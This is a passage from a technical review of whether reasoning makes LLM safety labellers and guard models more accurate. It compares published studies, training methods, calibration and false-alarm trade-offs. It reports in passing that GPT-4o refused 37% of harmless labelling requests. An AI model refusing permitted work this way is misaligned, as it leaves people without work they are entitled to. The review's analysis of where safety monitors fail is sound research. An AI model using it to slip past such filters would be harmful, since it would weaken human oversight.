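| Analyse the summary, then give the score | 0.64 |

Giving the score first did better on the relevance of summaries, at 0.51 against 0.44, but Chiang and Lee found neither order significantly better than the other across all the qualities. Both orders matched or beat the instruction to give only a score.

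They suggest that a model that will have to explain its score gives one that is easier to defend, and that such scores tend to be closer to human ones. When ChatGPT was allowed to answer freely, it usually replied with just a number, as it did when told to give only a score, yet the number was generally closer to the human rating. So changing a labeller's instructions can improve its scores even if it writes no reasoning. These ratings were of writing quality and came from one older model.

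Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, compared two prompts, mainly on harmful content. One asked for a verdict followed by an explanation of up to 50 words, and the other reversed the order. Across 30 models, putting the verdict first gave worse results on average, mainly because of the smaller models. This is what one would expect if the explanation contributed to the verdict. But the difference was small, and they measured it on reduced test sets of about 30 items each.

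*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes an experiment in which models that had been explaining each choice between two answers had to give the choice alone. Most became less consistent, especially weaker ones, while a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved slightly on the harder comparisons. However, consistency is only part of accuracy, because a labeller can make the same mistake every time.

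### Qwen 3 with thinking switched on and off

Some newer models have a built-in reasoning stage that the user can turn on or off. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used this switch to test three small Qwen 3 models (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters). The models had been trained to reason in general, but not specifically to judge. Each model judged every pair of replies in both orders, using RewardBench, a public collection in which one reply in each pair is known to be better.

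Averaged over the four categories of RewardBench, thinking raised accuracy by about 10 points at every size. Most of this came from two categories. In the 4-billion-parameter model, thinking added 19.0 points on reasoning (mathematics and code) and 18.7 on "Chat Hard", which contains deliberately difficult comparisons. It added only 1.0 on ordinary chat and 3.5 on safety. The two smaller models gained almost nothing on safety, and simpler methods often did more, as the safety results show:

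| Method | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, no thinking | 47.8% | 71.6% | 84.2% |
| Plain prompt, thinking | 48.1% | 71.7% | 87.7% |
| Three worked examples, no thinking | 55.7% | 78.4% | 90.6% |
| Seven worked examples, no thinking | 58.0% | 79.8% | 91.7% |
| Written rubric, no thinking | 44.0% | 84.5% | 95.3% |

As in Google's experiment, worked examples improved safety labels more than reasoning did. A likely reason is that the examples show the labeller which reply the test's creators consider better. A model that misunderstands their standard can't work this out by reasoning more. Jayarao and colleagues make a similar point about the rubrics, describing safety evaluation as a policy-driven task that depends on specific criteria.

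The rubrics had an unfair advantage, though, because the researchers wrote a separate one for each part of the test. The rubric for dangerous requests gave refusal as the correct behaviour, while harmless requests that chatbots often wrongly refuse had a different rubric. A labeller in real use isn't told in advance which kind of request it has received, and working that out is much of its job. The results also don't include thinking combined with a rubric or examples, so they can't show whether reasoning would help a labeller that had already been given the standard.

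Thinking modestly improved the largest model's accuracy. On safety, it corrected a wrong verdict in 6.15% of cases and made a correct one wrong in 2.70%, or roughly two corrections for every new mistake. On reasoning problems, the ratio was nearly ten to one. The safety verdicts also depended less on the order of the replies, with consistency rising from 88.9% to 93.4%. In a smaller test covering 23 languages, average safety accuracy rose from 78.6% to 83.0%, with a gain in every language except Vietnamese.

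By comparison, combining several verdicts made without thinking added less than a point on safety at every model size and tripled the compute. For the largest model, thinking used about 1.5 times as much compute as the plain prompt. The rubric used 1.3 times as much, and three worked examples used 3.6 times as much because the model had to reread them for every label.

The benefit of thinking may be larger than these figures suggest, because the models still explained themselves with it switched off. Judging by the cost estimates, the largest model still wrote about a quarter as much text as it read, far more than a verdict alone would require. Ariel and colleagues found that most of the published comparisons they examined had the same weakness: the models still explained themselves in the condition meant to exclude reasoning.

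### Thirty-seven models and five prompts

Biskupski and Kleber's study covered far more models than the others. It began with 37, ranging from tiny open models to GPT-4o, and tested them on 534 items, of which 416 concerned undesired content such as dangerous advice, illegal activity, malicious code and successful jailbreaks. The other 118 concerned factual correctness and similarity of meaning. A single person supplied the labels that counted as correct. The five prompts were:

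- **Verdict first:** a short task description, with the verdict before the explanation.
- **Explanation first:** the same description, with the order reversed.
- **Detailed criteria:** a list of rules, with the explanation first.
- **Chain of thought:** the detailed criteria plus worked examples.
- **Self-assessment:** the detailed criteria plus an instruction to write an answer to the user's question, compare it with the chatbot's, and check the assessment for errors.

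The fourth prompt's name, "chain-of-thought", is misleading because all five prompts ask for an explanation, and this one differs from the detailed criteria prompt only in its examples. GPT-4o got the study's highest score, an F1 of 0.96, with this prompt, but that doesn't show that reasoning helped. Models with at least 32 billion parameters generally did best with the longer prompts, while most smaller ones did better with simpler instructions.

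The self-assessment prompt is closer to a test of extra reasoning, since it adds several steps of analysis to the same rules. Its results were generally worse and less consistent than those from the detailed criteria alone. The researchers also asked six models to review their own explanations and verdicts and correct any errors. This made almost every combination of model and prompt worse. GPT-4o's F1 fell by only 0.01, while the two smallest models' scores fell the most. Both results suggest that once a labeller has written a short explanation, more analysis is as likely to overturn a correct verdict as to fix a wrong one.

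Models with built-in reasoning had no clear advantage either. Two versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, took exceptionally long to answer and scored no better than other models of similar or smaller size. But QwQ, another reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, scored well enough to reach the final round. These models differ from the others in much more than reasoning, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

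On the jailbreak items, the longer chain-of-thought prompt also often led models with up to 32 billion parameters to break the required output format, so only 74–85% of their answers were readable. When Biskupski and Kleber averaged F1 across test sets, they weighted each score by its number of usable answers. A prompt could therefore score well even if it left some items unlabelled, which is a problem for a filter that must decide on every message.

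### Why the studies disagree

The type of task is probably the most important difference. Sprague and colleagues found that chain of thought mainly helps models with calculations and other exact steps. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. The Qwen results fit this pattern, with large gains on mathematics and code and small ones on safety. Tasks that involve judging text gave mixed results in Sprague and colleagues' review of published work. Reasoning greatly improved one evaluation of dialogue but didn't improve essay scoring.

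Chain of thought helped on a set of moral questions, one of the exceptions that Sprague and colleagues discuss. Each question asks about two separate scenarios, and the model has to combine its answers. Labelling against a long policy is similar, so reasoning may help more there than with a simple choice between two replies.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) suggests a more general explanation, based on individual cases in which models judged answers with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped when the model had to check something explicitly, made little difference when the right choice was obvious, and made judgements worse when the model brought in irrelevant considerations. In the earlier example of the missed tablets, a labeller needs to work out what a double dose could do, so reasoning might well help. With step-by-step instructions for a bomb, there is little to work out, and a labeller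 that reasons at length may give too much weight to a polite tone or a warning at the end.

This could explain part of the difference between the two early studies. Bai and colleagues wrote half their comparisons to test subtle harms. Lee and colleagues drew theirs from a large collection of ordinary crowdworker comparisons, many of which probably had an obvious answer or no clear answer.

Model size also affects how much reasoning helps, but the results don't follow a simple rule. Bai and colleagues found the benefit in larger models, and among the Qwen models only the largest gained on safety. A very small model may not know enough about harm to write a useful analysis. But in the consistency experiment, weaker models depended more on their explanations than the strongest ones did, and Google's largest labeller gained little or nothing on harmlessness. Reasoning may help most in mid-sized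 models that know enough to analyse a case but don't reliably reach the right verdict without writing the analysis out. None of these studies tested that idea by varying only size and reasoning on the same harm labels.

The choice of model can also matter more than the prompt. On summaries, Google's largest labeller agreed with people 78.0% of the time and its smallest 62.7%, a far bigger gap than any Lee and colleagues got by adding reasoning to the prompt.

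Finally, the measured benefit of reasoning depends on what it is compared with, and the studies used different comparisons. A model forced to give only a score can do unusually badly, as in Chiang and Lee's experiment, which makes any explanation look valuable. A model that already has good examples is much harder to improve. In Lee and colleagues' tests on harmlessness, reasoning produced a gain of 1.2 points with the plainest prompt but a loss of 2.4 with the detailed prompt and two examples.

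## Does training a labeller to reason make it more accurate?

On the standard safety tests, training a labeller to reason seems to add little or no accuracy. The developers of reasoning guard models report large gains, but most of their comparisons change the model, the data or the training method along with the reasoning. Two studies trained the same small model on almost the same examples, once with reasoning and once without. One found that reasoning added 6.3 points of F1, and the other found no difference. Their scores for the model trained with reasoning were similar, but their scores for the one trained without it differed.

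### How GuardReasoner learned to reason

A reasoning prompt relies on whatever reasoning ability a model already has. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples of the output the developer wants. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three of Meta's general Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, in these steps:

1. They gathered about 127,000 examples from four public datasets of prompts and responses that already had safety labels.
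2. They gave GPT-4o each example together with its correct labels and asked for the reasoning that leads to them. This produced 460,000 short steps, or between three and four per example.
3. They fine-tuned the Llama models to write the steps and then the labels.
4. They had each fine-tuned model label the training examples several times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary. An example counted as hard if some answers were right and others wrong. Three more models, trained on different parts of the data, turned up additional hard examples.
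5. For each hard example, they paired a right answer with a wrong one and trained the model to prefer the right one, including its reasoning.

The last step minimises this loss:

loss = −α × log σ(A − B)

A measures how much more likely the right answer has become since step 3, and B measures the same for the wrong answer. The function σ turns the gap between A and B into a number between 0 and 1, so the loss shrinks as the model shifts towards the right answer. The weight α ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and is highest for examples that the models usually got wrong.

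GPT-4o already had the labels in step 2, so the Llama models learned from justifications of those labels rather than from attempts to work them out. When a dataset's label was wrong, GPT-4o still had to justify it.

The largest GuardReasoner model averaged an F1 of 84.09 over three tasks: detecting harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. The paper reports a lead of 5.74 points over GPT-4o with a reasoning prompt, although the averages it lists differ by 5.47 points. It also reports a lead of 20.84 points over Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta that writes no reasoning. The lead over WildGuard, which also writes no reasoning, was only 2.13 points.

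### Learning to reason by trial and error

GuardReasoner imitates reasoning that another model wrote, but a model can also develop its own through reinforcement learning. In *RSafe*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, this way on about 10,000 public examples. In the prompt, they listed 18 categories of unsafe content and told the model to reason before answering "safe" or "unsafe". The model answered each example four times, and a simple program rewarded answers with the right format and label, without checking the reasoning.

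Each answer's learning signal is its reward minus the group's average reward. If a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and three of the four are right, the average is 0.75. Each right answer then gets a signal of +0.25 and the wrong one gets −0.75, so the model becomes more likely to write the kind of reasoning that ended in the right label.

In *GSPR*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wanted a labeller that could apply whatever rules it was given. They varied the rules in the training prompts, drawing on 19 sets of categories with 167 policies in total. They first fine-tuned the model on 1,383 examples of reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Flash, then used reinforcement learning with an extra reward for naming the category of harm correctly.

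GSPR named the right category 78% of the time, against 30% for a version of RSafe trained on the same data. It was only slightly better at telling safe from unsafe (85.7% against 84.2%), and its answers were shorter, averaging 34 words against 188. With Qwen3-8B as the starting model, a version rewarded only for format and the safety label averaged 1,374 words per answer and got 84.4% right, while the full version averaged 78 words and got 86.4% right. Long reasoning wasn't necessary for these labels, though none of the versions was trained to give a label alone.

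### Reasoning in hidden states

*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) describes CoLaGuard, a labeller designed to keep the benefit of reasoning without the time it takes to write the reasoning out. A language model represents its progress through a text as long lists of numbers, called hidden states. Normally it uses the latest hidden state to choose a token, then reads that token back in before choosing the next. When CoLaGuard reasons, it skips choosing a token and instead reads back in the hidden state itself, blended with a weighted average of the tokens it would probably have chosen.

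The researchers first trained a model to write out the reasoning in GuardReasoner's dataset. They then replaced one written step at a time with a hidden one, retraining after each change, until the model took six hidden steps and wrote only the labels.

CoLaGuard averaged an F1 of 83.78 over ten test sets, compared with 83.77 for the GuardReasoner model of the same size. It took 342 milliseconds per label, while GuardReasoner took 4,408. When Sai and colleagues reduced the number of hidden steps from six to zero, CoLaGuard's F1 fell to 80.92.

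That fall suggests that the hidden steps help CoLaGuard, but it doesn't show that a labeller needs them. CoLaGuard had learned to rely on six steps, so removing them may reduce its performance more than training without them would have. A fair comparison needs a second model trained on the same examples to give labels immediately, and Sai and colleagues didn't include one.

### Why the early gains are hard to interpret

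GuardReasoner, which was trained for this task, outperformed GPT-4o, which was only given a prompt. About two thirds of the test items come from collections that also supplied GuardReasoner's training data, so it had been trained on similar cases labelled to the same standards. GPT-4o also refused 37% of the labelling requests. Liu and colleagues counted refusals as "harmful" in the harm tests, so every refusal to label a harmless item became a false alarm.

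Refusals may also explain GPT-4o's unusually large gain from a reasoning prompt in the same tests. The prompt raised GPT-4o's average F1 from 73.72 to 78.62, but raised GPT-4's only from 79.57 to 79.85. If the prompt made GPT-4o refuse fewer requests, its score could have improved without its judgement getting better.

Llama Guard 3 is a closer match for GuardReasoner because both started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. But Meta trained Llama Guard 3 on different data and for its own list of harms, so some of its apparent errors are probably differences in policy.

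Zheng and colleagues tested a version of RSafe without reasoning. Its F1 was 3 to 34 points lower than the full version's on five of six test sets. However, they don't say how they trained it. On five of the six sets, it scored within about two points of the version that had received no reinforcement learning, so it may have learned very little.

### The same model with and without reasoning

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* trained each model in two ways to isolate the effect of reasoning. One version was trained to write the reasoning followed by the labels, and the other to write only the labels. Both made one pass through GuardReasoner's training examples, with the same training settings. The paper reports averages over three training runs, scored in the same way as GuardReasoner.

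Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison before the preference training on hard examples. The table shows both sets of results as average F1.

| Study | Model | Labels only | Reasoning and labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | Llama, 1 billion | 74.71 | 81.01 | +6.30 |
| GuardReasoner | Llama, 3 billion | 72.74 | 81.94 | +9.20 |
| GuardReasoner | Llama, 8 billion | 67.48 | 83.34 | +15.86 |
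| LeanGuard | Llama, 1 billion | 81.42 | 81.35 | −0.07 |
| LeanGuard | T5, 220 million | 80.02 | 72.97 | −7.05 |

For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the two studies' scores with reasoning are almost the same. Their scores without reasoning differ by 6.7 points, which accounts for nearly all of the disagreement.

The label-only models' lower scores in the GuardReasoner study seem to come from a problem with the mixture of training data or the way the models learned from it. These models got worse as they got larger, when one would expect them to improve. They also got worse at recognising refusals when the researchers added three more datasets to WildGuard's, with the largest model's F1 on that task falling from 87.65 to 56.57. When trained on WildGuard's data alone, the largest model averaged 78.89, which reduces the apparent benefit of reasoning from 15.9 points to 4.5.

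The LeanGuard result is the stronger evidence, at least for this small model, because it shows that a good score is possible without reasoning, whereas a poor score without reasoning may only mean that one attempt at training failed.

This comparison doesn't rule out a small benefit from reasoning. Scores varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of up to 0.4. With three runs of each version, the difference has a margin of error of about 0.9 points, so reasoning could still add half a point. The reasoning version may also have needed more training, because it had much more text to learn. The released 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, which had three passes through the data and the extra preference training, scored 82.05 on the same tests. It beat the label-only model by 0.63 points, but the additional training could account for the difference.

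The T5 result is less informative. T5 is an older, smaller model, and the paper suggests it had trouble building on its own generated text. During training it was always given correct reasoning up to the next word, but in use it had to continue from its own text, including any mistakes. The paper treats this result only as supporting evidence.

The paper's best labeller, LeanGuard, is a 395-million-parameter classifier that generates no text. It reads the whole message in a single pass and has a separate output for each of the three labels. It averaged 82.90, slightly above the 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, with about a hundredth of the compute by the paper's estimate. Trained on a quarter of the data, it still reached 81.43. These results show that a small classifier can match a reasoning model on these tests. LeanGuard's small lead doesn't show that reasoning is harmful, because LeanGuard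 started from a newer base model.

The paper acknowledges that it tested only one way of teaching a model to reason, fine-tuning on GPT-4o's explanations. Reinforcement learning might produce more useful reasoning. The models were also small. The conclusion extends the finding to models with 3 billion parameters, but at that size the paper compares GuardReasoner with LeanGuard, not with a label-only version of the same model. The benchmarks may also be too easy for reasoning to help. The paper found that sampling a new chain of thought rarely changed the verdict, as one would expect if most cases were clear from the start.

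### What happens when the training labels are wrong?

The LeanGuard paper also claims that a reasoning model isn't more robust. Part of its evidence comes from an experiment with some training labels flipped at random.

| Share of labels flipped | LeanGuard F1 | T5 F1, labels only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.04 | 80.02 |
| 10% | 82.16 | 78.68 |
| 20% | 81.54 | 76.99 |
| 30% | 80.56 | 75.43 |

LeanGuard lost about 0.8 points for every 10% of labels flipped, and T5 lost almost twice as much. LeanGuard's smaller loss is useful to developers who can't afford careful labelling. However, neither model reasons, so the results can't show whether reasoning makes a labeller more or less sensitive to bad labels. The labels were also flipped at random, and random errors are easier to cope with than most real ones. Human labellers tend to make mistakes on the same kinds of difficult messages, and a model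 can learn a consistent mistake as if it were a rule. The paper's other evidence on robustness is that LeanGuard keeps more recall at a 1% false positive rate, a result that depends on its confidence scores.

### Labelling text and images together

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) extends the same author's comparison to conversations with images. Na trained ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter model that gives a probability of harm in a single pass, on data with the reasoning removed. The data came from GuardReasoner-VL, a 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard for text and images.

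| Average F1 | ResponseGuard, labels only | GuardReasoner-VL, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, all | 77.31 | 76.56 |
| Harmful prompts, all | 75.91 | 78.71 |
| Harmful prompts, text only | 77.76 | 78.74 |

ResponseGuard leads on responses because the average weights each test set by its size. It did better on the two largest text sets and worse on the three smaller ones. In a simple average of the six sets, the two models are practically tied, at 79.7 and 79.6.

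The reasoning model did better on prompts, especially on the two sets with images, where it led by 5.4 and 4.1 points. Na suspects the underlying problem is vision. The developers of both models left the component that interprets images unchanged during training, and the reasoning model gave the image little attention when producing its verdict. But a weakness that both models share can't by itself explain why one did better. GuardReasoner-VL may have done better because of its reasoning, a better vision component or its larger size. Na describes the comparison as evidence about reasoning, not as a controlled test.

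A label-only model is also fast enough to check a reply while the chatbot is still writing it. ResponseGuard can do this after every sentence. In Na's test, it interrupted 95% of harmful replies before they were complete, typically after 7% of the text. At the same setting, it interrupted 28.5% of harmless replies, which would make most chatbots too frustrating to use.

### How much does the reasoning cost?

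*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* estimates the extra cost with this formula:

cost of reasoning model / cost of classifier ≳ (T + 1) × (parameters of reasoning model / parameters of classifier)

T is the number of reasoning tokens. With 100 tokens, a reasoning model of 1.24 billion parameters and a classifier of 0.395 billion, the ratio is 101 × 3.14, or about 317. The paper gives a more cautious estimate of the saving, about a hundredfold.

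The formula assumes that the model reprocesses all the earlier text for each new token. In practice, models store their earlier calculations and process only the new token, and Na notes in the later paper that this reduces the computation in each step. If a message has 500 tokens and the reasoning has 250, the reasoning model processes 750 tokens once each, while the classifier processes 500. After accounting for the difference in model size, the reasoning model does roughly five times as much arithmetic as the classifier, rather than hundreds of times as much.

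The user can still face a long wait, because the model has to produce the tokens one after another. Measured times vary enormously:

| Reasoning model | Compared with | Time per label without reasoning | Time per label with reasoning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion | Same base model, labels only | 14 ms | 36 ms | 2.6 |
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion | Llama Guard 3 | 111 ms | 4,408 ms | 40 |
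| GuardReasoner-VL, 3 billion | ResponseGuard | 68 ms | 10,120 ms | 150 |

The first row comes from Liu and colleagues and the second from Sai and colleagues. Both teams ran GuardReasoner on a single chip of the same type, yet their times differ by a factor of more than 100. The most likely explanation is that Liu and colleagues processed many messages in parallel and divided the total time by the number of messages, while Sai and colleagues timed each message individually. The parallel figure is relevant to bulk labelling, where reasoning may be practical, and the individual figure to a live filter, where a four-second delay is a serious drawback.

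### Does reasoning help when the rules are long, new or conditional?

The usual benchmarks mostly test whether a labeller can recognise familiar kinds of harm. The best remaining argument for reasoning labellers is the LeanGuard paper's prediction that reasoning should be more useful where a decision takes several steps, for example when rules depend on each other.

OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard to reason about a policy supplied with the content, so it can apply new rules without retraining. LeanGuard has three fixed outputs and would need to be retrained. But a model can have the ability to read a policy without the ability to write out its reasoning, and vice versa.

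Li and colleagues tested several models on four datasets whose rules weren't in GSPR's training data. The models had to label each item as safe or unsafe and name the category of harm for unsafe items.

| Model | Writes reasoning | Safe or unsafe, accuracy | Category, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSPR (Qwen3-8B) | Yes | 93.1% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, no safety training added | Yes | 92.7% | 76.5% |
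| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | No | 91.3% | 77.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | Yes | 89.0% | 71.2% |
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion | Yes | 86.0% | 0.0% |

ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, writes about three words per answer. It still named the right category more often than gpt-oss-safeguard, which is more than twice its size and trained to reason about policies. GuardReasoner scored zero because it could answer only in the format it had learned, so training a model to reason doesn't necessarily enable it to apply new rules. These models differ in too many ways for the table to measure the effect of reasoning, but it shows that a model can apply a supplied list of rules without writing an analysis.

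Giving a labeller the right rules can make it considerably more accurate. When Zheng and colleagues gave RSafe the categories used by WildGuard's test set, its F1 on that set rose from 0.772 to 0.823. RSafe reasoned in both cases, so the improvement came from the rules. The rules also helped it match some strange labels. Given a rule about private information, RSafe flagged a request for Superman's home address as a privacy violation, which is correct according to the test set's labels.

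These tests use fairly simple lists of categories. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses difficult rules instead. It pairs each of its 1,000 conversations with three policies of increasing complexity. A policy contains about 21 rules on average, and the labeller has to identify every rule that the conversation breaks.

At the first level, the labeller can check each rule separately. At the second, rules affect each other. In the missed-tablets example, a pharmacy's policy might forbid its chatbot to state a dose, except to repeat the one printed on the packet. Another rule might require the chatbot to recommend calling a pharmacist whenever someone has missed a dose. The reply "double the dose" breaks both rules and doesn't qualify for the exception. The third level rewrites the policy in invented concepts and terms, so the labeller can't rely on what it already knows about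 safety.

GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models in the study, identified exactly the right set of rules in 54.0% of cases at the first level, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at the third. Exact matching is a strict standard because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If mistakes on different rules were independent, a model that judged 97% of individual rules correctly would get all 21 right only 53% of the time. By the same calculation, GPT-5.5's scores at the harder second and third levels correspond to judging about 95% and 91% of individual rules correctly. It probably judged most rules correctly even at the third level, though partly because many rules in each policy don't apply to the conversation.

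The falling scores show that connected and unfamiliar rules are harder to apply, which leaves more room for reasoning to help than on the older benchmarks, but they don't show that it does. The 15 models differ in size and training as well as in how they reason, so ranking them can't separate these effects. The test format also differs. General models read the full policy and list the broken rules, while guard models that can't produce such a list judge one rule at a time, which could account for some of the difference between the two groups. Separating the effect of reasoning from that of size requires running one model twice on the same policies, once with its reasoning and once with the reasoning cut off, as Ariel and colleagues did for mathematics.

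## What does reasoning do to the labeller's confidence?

Reasoning tends to push a labeller's confidence close to 0% or 100%, even when its verdict is wrong. This matters if a developer trains a model on the probabilities, or raises the threshold for blocking a message to avoid false alarms, but not if they only need a yes or no. In one experiment, a safety labeller limited to a 1% false positive rate caught 40.0% of harmful items without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

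### The soft labels in Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues ran into the problem in 2022 with their soft labels, the probabilities that their labeller gave to responses (A) and (B). Without reasoning, these probabilities were fairly well calibrated. A well-calibrated labeller that puts 80% on its choices is right about 80% of the time. Soft labels also gave much better training results than labels of exactly 0 or 1.

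When the labeller reasoned first, nearly all the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. If a chain of thought ends with "so (B) is the safer answer", the next letter is almost certain to be B, however close the decision was. The probability then mainly measures whether the letter matches the reasoning, not whether the choice is right.

Suppose the labeller compares the two replies about the missed tablets many times. Its reasoning favours the cautious reply in 70% of attempts and the double dose in the other 30%. After any single chain of thought, the cautious reply gets a probability of about 0.99 or about 0.01. The uncertainty only shows up in the average over many chains:

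0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.70

Sampling many chains for every label takes a lot of compute, so Bai and colleagues limited the labeller's probabilities instead. Keeping them between 20% and 80% slightly improved the chatbot's responses, and keeping them between 40% and 60% improved the responses further, though the researchers judged this informally. Without the limits, the chatbot learned to respond in more extreme ways.

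The limits reduce each label's influence on the preference model, but they don't restore the lost information. If nearly every label starts close to 0 or 1, nearly every label ends up at exactly 40% or 60%, so an obvious case and a near-tie still look equally certain.

### How a soft label becomes a reward

The gap d between a preference model's scores for two responses determines the probability P that the first response is better:

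P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

For a pair with the soft label p, training minimises this loss:

loss = −p log P − (1 − p) log(1 − P)

The slope of the loss with respect to d is P − p, so the loss is lowest when P equals p. Solving for d gives:

d = log(p / (1 − p))

| Soft label | Score gap the model learns |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 100% | Grows without limit |

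A label of 99% therefore produces a gap 11 times as large as a label of 60%. In reinforcement learning, the gap is the extra reward the chatbot gets for the preferred response. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for drifting too far from its original behaviour, and a larger gap makes that penalty matter less. This could explain the more extreme responses.

A preference model can't fit every pair separately, so some errors cancel out. If fully confident labels favour one kind of reply in 70% of similar pairs and the other kind in 30%, the model learns a score gap of about 0.85, the same as it would from 70% soft labels. Consistent mistakes don't cancel out. If the labeller always prefers the wrong reply, the model learns a gap of 0.2 in the wrong direction when the labeller's confidence is 55%, and 4.6 when it is 99%.

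The limits may also have helped for a reason unrelated to calibration. The same preference model also learned about helpfulness from human choices, so shrinking only the harmlessness gaps gives helpfulness more influence. This could make a chatbot less extreme even if the labels are no better.

### The same models with reasoning on and off

*Reasoning's Razor*, by Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple (2025), tested what happens when a labeller has to keep false alarms rare. The first task was labelling prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, with nine test sets. The second was hallucination detection, which means checking whether the documents supplied with an answer support it.

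They tested five general models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and three reasoning models (QwQ, K2-Think and a Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1). They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on GuardReasoner's data for the safety task, and used two existing Lynx models, which specialise in detecting hallucinations.

Each model labelled every item with reasoning on and with reasoning off. To turn reasoning off in the reasoning models, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning block. They then wrote the beginning of the verdict themselves and read the probabilities of the two possible labels, so a model with reasoning off could not write an explanation first.

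The table shows the safety results, averaged over the nine test sets.

| Model | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on | Recall at 1% false positives, off | Recall at 1% false positives, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 54.5% | 65.8% | 21.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 80.0% | 77.7% | 31.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 78.6% | 78.9% | 33.5% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 79.4% | 81.9% | 32.6% | 30.4% |
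| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 80.5% | 81.8% | 36.1% | 24.1% |
| QwQ | 80.4% | 80.6% | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| K2-Think | 81.7% | 82.4% | 39.8% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen version) | 81.9% | 80.2% | 39.9% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion, fine-tuned | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% |

Reasoning lowered recall at the 1% limit in all nine models, by 2 to 26 percentage points. Its effect on accuracy was less consistent. The largest accuracy gain the paper reports for a fine-tuned model, 11.1 points, was for the smaller Lynx model on hallucinations. The fine-tuned safety model gained 3.6 points, and two of the general and reasoning models became less accurate.

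Reasoning raised the smallest Llama's accuracy by 11.3 points, a larger gain than any general model made in the experiments described earlier. However, much of that gain probably came from a badly placed threshold. Accuracy depends on the threshold the labeller uses to separate safe from unsafe, which was a probability of 50% here. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Reasoning lowered the smallest Llama's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.73, so its scores separated harmful items from safe ones less well even though its accuracy rose.

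The fine-tuned model shows the same pattern, with AUROC falling from 0.88 to 0.86. On OpenAI's moderation test set, it was only 66.6% accurate without reasoning, yet its AUROC was 0.95. It ranked the items very well, but its classification threshold was in the wrong place. A developer could correct that just by moving the threshold.

### Why confident mistakes reduce recall

At the 50% threshold, the fine-tuned model with reasoning caught 76.9% of harmful items but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. To flag only 1% of safe items, a developer has to raise the threshold until about 14 of every 15 false alarms disappear. This is hard because, with reasoning, most scores were below 10% or above 90%, so the false alarms and the harmful items were mixed together among the high scores. It would be easy if the false alarms scored around 60% and the harmful items around 95%.

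If the flagged items were in random order, removing 14 of every 15 false alarms would remove the same share of the harmful items, and recall would fall to 76.9% / 15.3, or about 5%. Recall was actually 13.8%, so the order contained some information, but not much. Without reasoning, many more scores fell between 30% and 70%, and the mistakes had less extreme scores.

Chegini and colleagues also tracked confidence during the reasoning by cutting off the chain of thought after each token and measuring the probability of "unsafe" at that point. For one safe message, the probability from the 8-billion-parameter Llama without fine-tuning went from 9% at the start of the reasoning to 99% at the end.

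They then averaged these curves over all the safe items that the models had wrongly flagged, and the probability of "unsafe" rose steadily in both tasks. This average is one-sided because it includes only items that ended with the wrong label, so their curves had to finish high. Reasoning also removed 705 of the same Llama model's 1,095 false alarms and added 63 new ones. The false alarms it still made with reasoning were hard to tell apart from correct verdicts.

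### What this means for a million messages

Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages, of which 10,000 (1%) are harmful and 990,000 are safe. The table applies the fine-tuned model's results to this traffic.

| Setting | Safe messages flagged | Harmful messages caught | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off, 1% false positives | 9,900 | 4,000 | 29% |
| Reasoning on, 1% false positives | 9,900 | 1,380 | 12% |
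| Reasoning off, 5% false positives | 49,500 | 6,260 | 11% |
| Reasoning on, 5% false positives | 49,500 | 4,600 | 9% |
| Reasoning on, 50% threshold | 151,470 | 7,690 | 5% |

At the 1% limit, both versions wrongly flag the same number of innocent users, but the version without reasoning catches almost three times as many harmful messages. The difference shrinks as the limit loosens. With reasoning, a developer would have to accept about five times as many false alarms to catch 4,600 harmful messages.

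Real traffic could give quite different numbers, because the researchers set a separate threshold for each test set and averaged the results, whereas a real filter usually has one threshold for everything. Small test sets also make the measurement unstable. If a set contains 200 safe items, a 1% limit allows only two false alarms, so one odd item can move the threshold a long way. This may partly explain the most extreme results. On two of the nine sets, HarmBench and XSTest, the fine-tuned model caught nothing at the 1% limit with reasoning on, but 21.2% and 78.2% with it off.

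### Results from other guard models

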